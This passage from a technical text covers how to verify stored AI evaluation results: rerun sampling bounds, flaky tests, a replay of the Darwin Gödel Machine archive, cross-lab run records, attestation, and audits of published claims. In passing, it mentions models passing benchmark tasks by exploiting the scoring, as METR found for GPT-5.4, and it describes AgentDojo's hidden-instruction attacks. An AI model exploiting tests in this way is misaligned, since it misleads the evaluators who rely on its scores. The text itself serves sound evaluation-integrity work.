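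The formula covers only samples without failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 157 cases to keep the bound below 3 percent. The checker has to choose between the plans beforehand, because adding cases only after seeing a failure raises the chance of accepting a bad result.

Ding and colleagues' study of offline grading shows how easy it is to count too many patches as evidence. None of their 281 patches failed, and putting 281 into the formula gives a bound of 1.1 percent. But the offline option changed nothing for 222 of them, so those patches add no evidence. The other 59 give a bound of 4.95 percent, which is why the study could not rule out a failure rate of 3 percent.

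Repeated runs don't add cases either; they only show whether the result for each case is stable. Each of the 59 patches ran three times offline, and counting all 177 runs as separate cases would give a bound of 1.7 percent. But the three runs of a patch aren't independent, because if the image lacks a package that the patch needs, all three will fail.

Patches for the same task may not be independent, because they face the same tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives this warning about the 59 patches it regraded under relaxed tests, which came from only 25 tasks. If tasks are the independent units, the bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.3 percent.

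Ding and colleagues advise sampling directly from the exposed cases and checking beforehand that there are enough of them. Their sampling frame contained 91 Go tasks, the only kind the offline option affected. Even if all 91 had been usable and had passed, the bound per task would have been 3.24 percent, so no sample from that frame could have met a 3 percent tolerance for tasks.

### Rules for crashes and flaky tasks

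Anyone who decides how to count a crash after seeing the results can tell which choice favours the stored result. Ding and colleagues' follow-up study was inconclusive because of one crash in a reference run. They suggest that future studies run the reference solution a fixed number of times before the comparison and exclude tasks on which it sometimes fails.

Benchmark builders already screen tasks this way. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) runs each reference solution three times, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and keeps a task only if the verdicts agree. This removed 6.8 percent of the candidate tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4 percent of those from SWE-rebench. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* used 20 runs for tests that had behaved inconsistently. Three runs remove the flakiest tasks but leave many mildly flaky ones, because a test that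 fails one run in ten will pass three in a row 73 percent of the time. It will pass 20 in a row only 12 percent of the time.

Retrying a reference solution until it passes hides unreliable tasks rather than exposing them. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries failed reference runs up to ten times. A task whose reference solution passes only a third of the time would almost certainly pass this check, and its verdicts would remain unreliable.

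Excluding tasks also changes what a score covers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on Epoch AI's machines, and notes that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model that passes 300 of the remaining 484 tasks scores 62.0%, but 60.0% if the evaluator counts the 16 excluded tasks as failures. The checker therefore has to use the same list of tasks as the stored result.

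A crash caused by the container or the machine is neither a pass nor a fail. The plan can allow a set number of repeats before the case is listed as unfinished. It should also specify how many unfinished cases would make the whole check invalid. Ding and colleagues set this limit at 10 percent of tasks in their runs of the reference and empty patches.

### Instability, resource effects and drift

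| Pattern in the reruns | Class | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Runs under the normal limits disagree with each other | Instability | The test itself, with more runs |
| Normal runs agree, but runs with fewer resources give another verdict | Resource effect | The limits in the run record and the load on the machine |
| Normal runs agree with each other but not with the stored verdict | Drift | Test lists, packages, network access, then a second machine |

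With only a few reruns, a case can end up in the wrong row. If a test passes half the time and the stored verdict is a pass, three reruns will all fail 1 time in 8, which looks like drift. With six reruns, the chance of this falls to 1 in 64.

Resource effects are harder to detect because less memory or processor time may only make an occasional failure more frequent. Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the test suites of 52 software projects 300 times under each of 16 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network limits. Of 608 flaky tests, 283 (46.5 percent) had a significantly different failure rate under at least one restriction than they had without restrictions.

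One test failed in 2 of 300 runs with four processor cores and in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core. A checker that ran it three times with a tenth of a core and took the majority verdict would still record a pass about 82 percent of the time. A check with three runs per setting detects strong resource effects but misses most weak ones.

### Replaying the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The largest replay of this kind covers the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), in which coding agents modify their own code. DGM tests each new version on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and keeps the versions in an archive. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), DGM is more likely to choose a version to modify next if it has a higher score and if fewer new versions have already been made directly from it. The stored results therefore affect which versions DGM modifies as well as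 how the versions rank.

The archive holds 6,006 evaluations of 245 agent versions, each evaluation being one version's attempt at one task. They come from the full system and two reduced ones, one without self-improvement and the other without open-ended exploration. Ding and colleagues asked whether two decisions would survive a rerun of the tests:

- The choice of the best agent among eight versions of the full system. The winner had solved 100 of 200 tasks, and the runner-up 87.
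- The ranking of the three systems by their best agents. The full system had 100 of 200, the system without self-improvement 23 of 59, and the system without exploration 14 of 60.

They replayed 1,929 evaluations of 15 agent versions. They ran each evaluation three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor, always in a fresh container with 8 GiB of memory and no network. All 11,574 runs finished without timing out or being killed for using too much memory. The runs took 68.55 container-hours in total, or about 21 seconds each.

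Two evaluations were unstable with four processors. They were also the only two whose majority verdict changed with a quarter of a processor, so the study found no resource effect separate from instability. Both belonged to one task from Sphinx, a program for writing documentation. If all evaluations are independent, the upper bound on the rate of instability is 0.33 percent. If the two are instead counted as one unstable task among 200, the upper bound is 2.35 percent.

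The replay restricted only the processor, and all its tasks came from three Python projects. In the Python projects that Silva and colleagues studied, restricting memory affected far more tests than restricting the processor, though nearly all the tests affected by memory came from one project. So the replayed tests' stability with a quarter of a processor is weak evidence that they would stay stable with less memory.

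Another 23 evaluations (1.19 percent) gave the same verdict in all six runs, but a different one from the archive.

| Cause | Evaluations | Change from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| A revised test list no longer required one test (one Astropy task) | 7 | Fail to pass |
| Required tests fetch an external web address (two Sphinx tasks) | 9 | Pass to fail |
| Not found (one Django task) | 7 | Fail to pass |

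Ding and colleagues found the revised list without running any container, by grading the archive's 6,006 stored test logs again. The new verdicts matched the stored ones for 5,999 logs, and the other seven were the Astropy evaluations. Regrading logs is a sensible first check because it separates a change in the scoring rules from a change in how the tests run. The Sphinx disagreements arose because the original runs had network access and the replay did not, so neither verdict is a measurement error.

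One of the researchers repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine. The seven Django evaluations had passed in every run on the first machine, but on the second they failed in every run, as they had in the archive, with similar database errors. With four processors, the two machines gave different majority verdicts on 10 of the 1,929 evaluations. The code commits and patch hashes matched on both machines, so the disagreements presumably came from some unrecorded difference between the machines or their runtime environments.

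Six runs of the Django cases agreed perfectly with each other, so the results looked as though they had drifted since the archive was made. Because all six runs used the same machine, they could not show whether the archive or the machine was unusual. A checker who finds unexplained drift should therefore repeat those cases on another machine before correcting the stored result.

Rebuilt container images changed more verdicts. With images from October 2026, 16 majority verdicts (0.83 percent) differed from the second machine's verdicts with the original images. Eight of these were for Astropy evaluations that failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The old images had version 7.4.0 of pytest, the program that runs the tests, and the new ones had 7.1.2. The old logs contain errors from the test suite, but Ding and colleagues did not try changing only the pytest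 version, so the cause is unproven. The other changes involved unstable tests and tests that depend on timing.

### Why the decisions survived

The best agent and the order of the systems stayed the same in every comparison, mainly because the margins were wide. At least 13 verdicts would have had to change, all in the runner-up's favour, to produce a different best agent. Seven changes would have been enough to swap the top two systems, if all seven had turned failures into passes for the best agent without self-improvement.

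There were 23 drifted verdicts, more than three times that number, so the systems' ranking also depended on which systems' verdicts changed. None of the changes affected the system without self-improvement, and 22 affected the eight leading versions of the full system. For the best agent and the runner-up, gains and losses cancelled out exactly.

The study therefore provides little evidence about close decisions. If the runner-up had been one task behind, a single unfavourable change could have produced a tie. DGM makes much closer decisions during its search. Its published code requires a new version to solve four of its first ten tasks before testing it further, so one wrong verdict could end that version's evaluation. Ding and colleagues could not replay this rule because 38 of the 89 versions they checked had fewer recorded successes than it requires.

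Small scoring errors could also accumulate during a search. Under the selection formula in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, lowering a version's score from 50% to 49% reduces its weight in the draw by about 5 percent. This rarely changes which parent is drawn, but when it does, the search produces different descendants, whose patches are not in the archive. Rerunning stored patches can therefore test the decisions at the end of a search, but testing the intermediate choices would require a new search.

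### Checking laboratory A's 62%

Suppose a customer will accept A's model only if it scores at least 55%, and an auditor learns that a library in the test image has changed. The model worked in a separate image, so its repairs remain valid. Traces show that the tests for 25 of the 62 stored passes load the library. These 25 are the exposed cases for this decision, because only a lost pass can lower the score.

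The score would fall below 55% if eight passes became failures. The auditor is now asking about 25 particular verdicts, so the calculation can use their exact number in place of the formula for an unlimited population. If eight of the 25 would fail, the probability that seven random draws miss all eight is

(17/25) × (16/24) × (15/23) × (14/22) × (13/21) × (12/20) × (11/19) = 4.0%

With six draws it would be 7.0 percent, so the auditor needs seven.

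| Score the customer requires | Lost passes that would reverse the decision | Repairs to draw, if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8 | 7 |
| 60% | 3 | 16 |
| 62% | 1 | 24 |

Election auditors also need larger samples when margins are smaller. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) distinguishes two ways of checking a reported winner. If auditors draw ballots and estimate the result afresh, halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample. If they can compare individual records with the ballots, halving the margin only about doubles it. Similarly, an auditor of an AI evaluation can compare A's verdicts one by one if they have them separately, but has to estimate the score afresh if they have only the total.

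At 21 seconds a run, testing all 25 repairs three times would take less than half an hour of container time, so the auditor may as well test them all and avoid sampling error. Sampling is useful when the tests are slow or need expensive equipment.

Before starting, the auditor writes down what will follow from each outcome:

- **Accept.** The reference solutions pass, and all the drawn repairs keep their verdicts in every run. The 62% can then support the customer's decision, though the auditor has not shown that it is exact.
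- **Repair.** Some verdicts change, and the auditor finds a cause that affects a known set of tasks. Suppose a repair fails because the new library has dropped a function, and a search finds that function in two more of the stored passes. The auditor reruns all three, and all three fail. The corrected score is 59%, which still meets the 55% requirement.
- **Rerun in full.** The cause remains unknown and further changes could reverse the decision, or the sample reaches its planned limit without settling the matter. The auditor then runs the tests on all 100 final states. If the cause also affects the image in which the model works, or if A kept no final files, A has to run new attempts.

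The planned limit also comes from election practice. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) suggests fixing a maximum sample size in advance and counting every ballot if the sample reaches that size without confirming the outcome.

An auditor should not calculate a new score from a sample that finds problems. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that election auditors generally may not overturn a reported result on statistical grounds alone, because they might replace a correct outcome with a wrong one. They do a full hand count instead. Likewise, if one of seven repairs fails for no known reason, the auditor should treat the 62% as unconfirmed until the full rerun is complete, rather than subtract a seventh of the 25 exposed passes and report 58%.

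## Accepting a result from another laboratory

Before laboratory B relies on laboratory A's score of 62%, it has to assess the run record that A sends. A may have forgotten to record some inputs, withheld others as confidential, or described some in words that mean something different at B. Because A benefits from a high score, B can't assume that gaps in the record are accidental.

Two evaluators can use the same name for different measurements. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that LLaMA 65B has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluators used different harnesses. It also compares two programs that calculate perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. One program averages the model's total error over tokens and the other over words, so the same total error for Llama-2-7B gives a perplexity of 5.47 in the first and 8.79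 in the second.

### A field-by-field comparison

B wants to compare A's 62% with its own model's 65%, so everything except the model should match. Suppose A sends a shortened run record, and B checks it one input at a time.

| Input | A's record | B's setup | Result | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, tests and scorer | Hashes | Same hashes | Match | |
| Decoding settings, step limit, network policy | Temperature 0.7; 50 steps; off | Same | Match | |
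| Container image | Digest c03b… | Same tag, another digest | Mismatch | Rerunning tests on A's repairs; new attempts for the model's own work |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Mismatch | Durations in B's log |
| Memory | "4 GB" | 4 GB reserved, 4 GB kill limit | Unknown | A's kill limit |
| Crashed attempts | Blank | None occurred | Unknown | Exit codes from A |
| Harness instructions | Withheld | B's own | Unknown | Disclosure, or both models in one harness |
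| Serving software | "Not disclosed" | B's own servers | Unknown | Nothing; B limits its claim to A's service as it was in March |

Laboratory B counts an unknown field in laboratory A's report as a mismatch until evidence shows that the field doesn't matter, because wrongly accepting a result usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. Treating blanks as matches would also reward A for leaving out settings that make its score harder to compare.

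B can settle some fields without running a model:

- B's log shows that two of its 65 passes took longer than 30 minutes. If B counts them as failures, its score is 63%. (This works only if the model didn't know its time limit, since a model that knows may hurry.)
- A's exit codes show that four attempts crashed and that A counted them as failures. Had they finished, A's score would have been between 62% and 66%.
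- A's kill limit was 12 GB, three times B's. Extra memory may have raised A's score but is unlikely to have lowered it, so it doesn't explain B's lead.

The three-point lead could now be anything from a one-point lead to a three-point deficit, before B allows for chance. The memory limits still differ, but a mismatch undermines B's claim only if it could have produced the lead. For some inputs, such as the order of the tools, nobody can predict which model a difference will favour.

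The comparison leads to one of three outcomes:

- B accepts the score if every field matches or evidence has settled it.
- B accepts the score after running a sample again if the open fields affect only work that B can repeat from A's files, such as the tests. The margin of the decision determines the sample size. B should draw the sample itself, after A has sent hashes of all the files, so that A can't replace a weak repair first.
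- B reruns the evaluation if an open field could have affected what the model read or did, or if A kept only the total.

Without the withheld instructions, B shouldn't use A's score to compare the models, because harness differences have caused some of the largest measured changes in scores. B has to run A's model in its own harness and image, which takes 100 new attempts. If the provider has withdrawn the model, B can publish both scores but shouldn't rank the models. To confirm only that A's 62 stored repairs pass the tests, B doesn't need the instructions and can check a sample of the repairs.

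### Every Eval Ever

This comparison is easier if both laboratories use the same fields. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for evaluation results, with one JSON document for each run. It covers five kinds of information:

- The source includes who ran the evaluation, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a run or from a document such as a paper.
- The model section gives the model's name and the provider's platform or local serving program.
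- The configuration holds settings such as temperature. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as absent and doesn't fill in a default.
- The results include each metric's range and whether a higher score is better.
- An optional companion file holds the prompts, outputs and scores for individual tasks, and the tool calls of agents. The main document can hold the file's checksum and number of rows, so that B can detect a changed or shortened copy.

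The format also requires the name and version of the harness, but few other fields, so that contributors can add older results with incomplete documentation. The date the record was created is required, but the settings and the date of the run are optional. For a hosted model, B needs the date of the run, because the provider may have updated the model between the run and the creation of the record.

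Every Eval Ever gives each run its own identifier and has no cache key, because its designers did not want to assume that a fixed set of parameters identifies an evaluation. Two runs with identical settings therefore remain separate records, and a laboratory considering reuse has to decide whether either one suits its purpose.

Contributors can convert existing logs automatically, but the converter sometimes fills in missing values. If a sample from lm-evaluation-harness has no numeric score, the converter enters zero and marks the answer as incorrect. For HELM, a harness from Stanford, it uses the retrieval date if it finds no date for the model calls. The receiving laboratory would then see a failure or a date instead of a missing value, so it should also ask for the original log.

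### How much public results leave out

In May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models. Batzner and colleagues found that 98 percent of the results did not identify the platform that served the model. Because some sources contribute far more results than others, the researchers also calculated averages that weight the 31 source formats equally. By that measure, 27 percent of results identified the platform and 23 percent gave the temperature. Over 70 percent of the results in the database came through a single site for research papers, so some of the missing settings may be in the papers themselves.

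*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines results from this database with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the body). Reuel, Chim and colleagues checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric had the minimum information needed for a rerun. For an ordinary benchmark, this was only the temperature and the maximum response length. For agents, it also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits.

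| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one required field | 96.5% |
| Lacking the maximum response length | 95.6% |
| Lacking the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent results lacking the plan and the limits | 100% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organizations that differ by more than 5 percent | 51.9% of 181 |

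Even the 3.5 percent that pass would have unknown fields in B's comparison, because the minimum excludes the random seed and the hardware.

Developers know the most about their own runs but reported less about them than outside evaluators did. Across the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both, the developers' records had 0.0 percent of the basic fields filled in on average, compared with 16.6 percent for the outside evaluators' records.

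The disagreements between organizations are harder to interpret because the 5 percent threshold does not account for chance. Two identical runs of A's benchmark would differ by more than five points about one time in five, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance variation that a better record would not explain.

Evaluation Cards also replaces a bare benchmark name with a path through five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For instance, the path for a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH shows that the score is the accuracy on one split of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis. B can use this path to check whether two scores on "MATH" cover the same problems.

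### What a complete form can omit

A laboratory can fill in every field and still omit a dependency that nobody knew about. Batzner and colleagues found one when they reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones task by task. On the Entity-Matching benchmark, none of their examples matched the official ones, although the benchmark name and HELM recipe were the same. The data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different examples. Only hashes of the individual examples revealed the difference.

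On another benchmark, the official responses from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero. The rerun produced text and low but nonzero scores, which suggests a fault in the original serving setup. Someone who saw only the official totals would probably have concluded that the models were bad at the task. Some smaller differences remained unexplained because the official records lacked details about serving.

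Software can also compile the list of inputs. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose an inventory of a system's model, packages, container and outputs, with hashes for many of them. Automation reduces the chance of forgetting an input, but they note that programs for listing software components often give different lists for the same software. If A and B use different programs, their inventories may differ even when their environments are the same.

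### Hashes and signatures

B can use a hash to check that A's verdict file hasn't changed. A publishes the hash of the file, and B calculates the hash of the copy it receives. If the two match, B has the file that A hashed. B should get the published hash by a separate route, because someone who altered the file in transit could also replace a hash sent with it.

A signature also identifies the sender. A signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed it. B has to trust that the key pair belongs to A and that nobody has stolen the private key. Hashing and signing take almost no effort, but neither shows that A's verdict is correct.

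A "verified" label on a public result can refer to who submitted it or to how it was produced. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a result gets a verified checkmark on the coalition's site if an organization submits it through its own account, which confirms who sent the number. In Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, "verified" means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's job service with Inspect, which is evidence of how the result was produced. The EvalEval Coalition also notes that model authors can hide results on their own model pages, so B shouldn't assume that A's page shows every score.

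### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave can produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. The processor signs the attestation with a key that should never leave the chip.

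Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for evaluations in which the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its tasks:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a measurement of the image, together with this key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the measurement. The developer then encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with its code and tasks.
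3. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the model and produces one total result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the weights, code and tasks. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

B could then confirm which weights produced A's 62% without seeing the weights. But this design publishes only the total score, so B couldn't remove faulty tasks or look for crashes. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that links each response to its input and to a hash of the weights. That system would suit someone who reuses individual responses.

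Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. That is 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor. (The 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares ordinary processors without an enclave to the graphics processor.) The researchers expect an overhead as low as five times on graphics processors that support enclaves.

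The enclave's limited memory also required compressing the model's weights to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, and a 16-bit version scored 58.9% on the graphics processor, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could read at once. An attested score may therefore come from a weaker version of the model than the one customers use.

B also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people with access to the machine. In 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which places a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard. Schneier writes that it requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes about three minutes. According to SecurityWeek, attackers can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and can use stolen keys to run AI workloads outside Nvidia's protection. The attack requires physical access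 to the machine, which A has when it uses its own hardware. B should therefore give more weight to an attestation from a machine held by a cloud provider or an auditor than to one from a machine in A's building.

| Mechanism | What B can conclude | What B has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the one that A hashed | The route by which the hash arrived | Almost none |
| Signature | The holder of A's key signed the file | A's care of its key, and A's honesty about the contents | Almost none |
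| Hardware attestation | This software and these weights produced this output | The chip's manufacturer, the enclave's software, and anyone with physical access | 2.2 to 48 times in the prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation produced this output | The mathematics and the proof software | High |

A zero-knowledge proof lets B verify a calculation mathematically without seeing the confidential data it uses. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours such proofs because they don't depend on trusted hardware, but treats the amount of computation they require as the main obstacle. It also describes having several providers run the same work, which is reliable if at least one is honest.

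None of these mechanisms proves that the declared inputs were sufficient to determine the result. Suppose Kang and Yoo's program, which fetched live Wikipedia articles, had run twice in an enclave with network access. The hashes of the code, weights and questions would have matched, and both attestations would have been valid, but some answers would have differed. In the formula *y* = *f*(*d*, *h*, *ε*), an attestation confirms *d* and *y* but does not show whether *h* affects *y*.

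Attestation reduces the number of hidden dependencies because a measurement of the whole software image includes libraries that nobody thought to list. But the measurement doesn't cover material from outside the enclave or the load on the machine. If the measurement changes, it also doesn't show whether the change affects the score.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) links an output to a signed statement and a fresh random number, which prevents the reuse of an old statement, but it leaves open what this link establishes when the model's output varies between runs. If A ran its benchmark five times in an enclave and sent B only the best score, the attestation would still be genuine, and B would need a log of all five runs to detect the selection.

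### Confidential harnesses and prompts

A laboratory may have good reasons to withhold its instructions or tasks. Published tasks can end up in a model's training data, and a harness may be a commercial asset. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. It also asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the model and its settings, the harness, the tools, the budget, and their checks for problems such as cheating. For agent evaluations, however, it makes these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

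That exception conflicts with the guidance's own requirements for comparisons. OpenAI distinguishes estimates of the most a model can do from controlled comparisons between models. For a controlled comparison, the evaluator should use the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses and report the tasks, tools, scoring method and budget. If A withholds its harness, its 62% may be a useful estimate of what its model can do, but it can't support B's comparison.

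The argument for full disclosure is that outsiders can't check a result without seeing how it was produced. Ristea and Mavroudis cite recent studies arguing that others can reproduce results only if researchers record model versions, configurations, prompts and execution traces. An example in OpenAI's guidance also supports disclosure, at least to evaluators. METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but lowered it to about 6 hours after reviewing the attempts and excluding successes that exploited the scoring. OpenAI gives METR and another evaluator, Apollo, access to its models' reasoning for some of its evaluations.

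Full disclosure has a drawback too, since a published benchmark may soon stop measuring ability. That is mainly a reason to protect the tasks. It is a weaker reason to hide time limits, the treatment of crashes or the token budget, because knowing these would not help a model answer. A developer that decides for itself what is confidential can also withhold whatever makes its score look weak.

A can make a confidential prompt partly checkable by publishing its hash. B could then tell whether two of A's results used the same prompt, and A couldn't secretly change the prompt later. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines this idea with attestation. A funding agency signs and publishes hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software before evaluation begins. An independent verifier then checks the enclave's attestation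 against that list. Applicants could confirm that the agency used the approved prompt, but not that the prompt was fair.

A hash doesn't resolve the unknown field for B, because it doesn't reveal how A's instructions differ from B's. A neutral evaluator could resolve it by running both models in A's harness under a confidentiality agreement and giving both laboratories the individual verdicts. B still wouldn't know the instructions, but they would be the same for both models.

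## Relying on stored results in an audit

An auditor uses laboratory A's 62% result to support a claim, for example that A tested its model properly before release or that the product on sale meets a customer's minimum score. Even a correct result may not support the claim if A did not keep the evidence linking the two, or if the claim is about a different system from the one A tested. The auditor should therefore write down the exact claim first, then check whether anyone could derive it again from what A kept.

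### A census of published claims

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, carried out this check on Inspect Evals, a public collection of contributor-written evaluations for UK AISI's Inspect framework. They found 129 candidates at one fixed commit. They excluded AgentDojo, which they had already audited, and four evaluations that download at least one file or image whose contents can change. One of these, SWE-Lancer, fetches container images under a movable tag, the same weakness that caused laboratory B's false hit. The remaining 124 were all the eligible evaluations at that commit.

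For each of the 124 evaluations, the researchers looked for a past claim, such as a ranking of two models, and for the evidence needed to recalculate it. They searched the repository, the papers and documentation it cites, and the files linked from those. Only 14 evaluations had enough evidence for a calculation, so the researchers had to stop work on the other 110. Seven of those 110 were among ten evaluations drawn at random from the 124 for separate treatment. The table gives the reasons for stopping work on the remaining 103.

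| First requirement missing | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Source files or outputs that can be tied to each other and to the claim | 47 |
| Outputs from several models on the same tasks | 35 |
| The judge model's decisions, with the responses it judged | 9 |
| One type of measure that all the outputs share | 4 |
| Metrics that address the same question | 4 |
| A rule for missing outcomes | 2 |
| A single claim to check | 1 |
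| The final state of the environment | 1 |

The researchers checked the requirements in a fixed order and counted only the first one each evaluation failed. The counts in the later rows are therefore minimums, because an evaluation counted in the first row may also lack its judge's decisions.

Some of the evidence for the audit was missing, even where it would have taken little space to store. MMIU, a benchmark of questions about sets of images, has a public dataset of about 25.5 GB, but nobody had published the models' answers, which would fit in a small file. Agent Bench's scorer runs scripts on the machine as the agent left it, but nobody had saved those final states. In InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises, one Gemini run stopped after 42 of 78 tasks. Counting the other 36 as failures would report failures that nobody observed, and dropping them would leave a score that covers only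 42 tasks.

These figures describe one collection at one commit, and Qin and Tong do not offer them as a rate for AI evaluation in general. The researchers searched only public sources, so an auditor with access to a developer's own logs might find much of what was missing. Inspect's logs can hold the inputs, outputs and scores of every sample, so contributors who use it already have a way to save most of this. It is not yet known whether a stricter release format would have prevented many of the 110 stops, and the researchers propose to test this on new evaluations.

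### Evidence, readings and claim

Once the evidence exists, the auditor still has to decide how to read it. Qin and Tong separate three things. The evidence, *D*, is everything kept from the run that bears on the claim. A reading, *f*, is a complete rule for turning that evidence into a result, including which attempts count, how to treat missing ones and how to average. The readings that reviewers accept as reasonable form a family, *F*. The claim, *q*, is the question put to the result. If *V*(*f*; *D*) is the result under reading *f*, the possible answers are

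*I* = {*q*(*V*(*f*; *D*)) : *f* in *F*}

The evidence settles the claim if this set has exactly one member.

Laboratory A counted its four crashed attempts as failures and got 62.0%. Leaving them out would give 62/96, or 64.6%. Laboratory B's model scored 63% under the same time limit, which falls between those two scores.

| Claim about A's model | Crashes counted as failures | Crashes left out | Settled? |
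|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact score | 62.0% | 64.6% | No |
| It scores at least 55% | True | True | Yes |
| It scores lower than B's model | True | False | No |

The auditor can confirm the second claim without deciding how to treat crashes. For the other two claims, the auditor has to justify one way of treating them or report the answer under each.

### The AgentDojo reversal

AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The score is the share of attacks that succeed, so lower is better. Qin and Tong calculated the score in five ways from the public records of three models, without rerunning the models.

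| Reading | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| All available runs | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Average over groups of tasks | 1.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Only runs in which the agent completed the user's task | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| Worst group of tasks | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

The published percentages correspond to 131 successful attacks in 629 runs for Gemini and 171 in 629 for GPT-4o-mini. The public records apparently contain 320 more Gemini runs, only three of which had successful attacks, so Gemini's rate drops to 14.1% when all runs are included.

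Gemini ranks below GPT-4o-mini in the last two rows. In the fourth row, this is because attacks on Gemini succeeded more often when it also completed the user's task, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often when it did. Claude ranks first in every row, so an auditor can conclude from the records that it resists attacks best under all five readings.

Stored results settle the full ranking only if the auditor rejects the readings that reverse it. The researchers accepted the first two readings for their main analysis. Under both, the order is always Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o-mini. They classed the other three as disputed and used them only in a wider check. A bank that fears data theft would want to count every successful attack, including those that stopped the agent from doing its job. A company that would notice an unfinished task might worry more about attacks that succeed while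 everything appears normal, and would prefer the fourth reading.

Someone could also manipulate the outcome by choosing which readings to accept. On BEIR, a benchmark of search systems, one system wins under all five readings that Qin and Tong accepted. When they tried all 25 combinations of metric and cutoff that the scoring program could compute, the winner changed and no pair of systems kept the same order throughout. A developer could accept only the readings that favour its model, and a critic could keep adding readings until the results no longer supported any conclusion. Qin and Tong recommend that future audits fix the list before anyone sees the outcomes.

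Results can disagree even when nobody disputes how to read them. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, a run of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 36.3% with partial credit, compared with 21.6% for an earlier run of Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 fully completed 5 of the 34 tasks, while Haiku 4.5 completed 4. The researchers accepted both readings, so anyone claiming that one run beat the other would have to name the measure.

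### Why a fresh run can't replace lost evidence

Qin and Tong reject rerunning the benchmark as a way to check a past claim when A has lost its evidence, because new model calls, judge decisions or sandbox runs create new evidence. In their notation, *D* has changed, so the calculation answers a new question. For this reason, they kept the 110 stops in their census instead of filling the gaps with new runs.

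Suppose A kept only its total, and the auditor runs the 100 tasks and gets 60%. Chance alone could explain the two-point difference, so the new score is compatible with A's. But it would be just as compatible if A had wrongly counted two failures as passes in March, or if the model had passed two of the tasks by exploiting the tests. The auditor has learned roughly what the model scores today, but very little about whether A calculated its score correctly.

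If a benchmark uses a judge model and the original evaluator stored the responses but not the judge's decisions, an auditor who runs the judge again may get a different decision on the same response, even if the provider still offers the same judge. The auditor can use the stored response as historical evidence, but not the new decision.

Rerunning the tests on A's stored repairs is a partial exception, because it produces new verdicts on the files that A's model produced in March. A missing repair is therefore more serious than a missing verdict, since an auditor can rerun the tests to replace a verdict only if the repair was stored.

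How much A needs to keep depends on the claim. Qin and Tong recommend the least evidence that is sufficient to answer the stated question. For A's benchmark, this would be roughly as follows:

| Claim | Evidence A needs to keep with the run record |
|---|---|
| The model passed at least 55 of the 100 tasks | The verdict on each task and the rule for crashes |
| The tests graded the repairs correctly | The final files, the tests and the test image |
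| The model earned its passes honestly | The trajectories |
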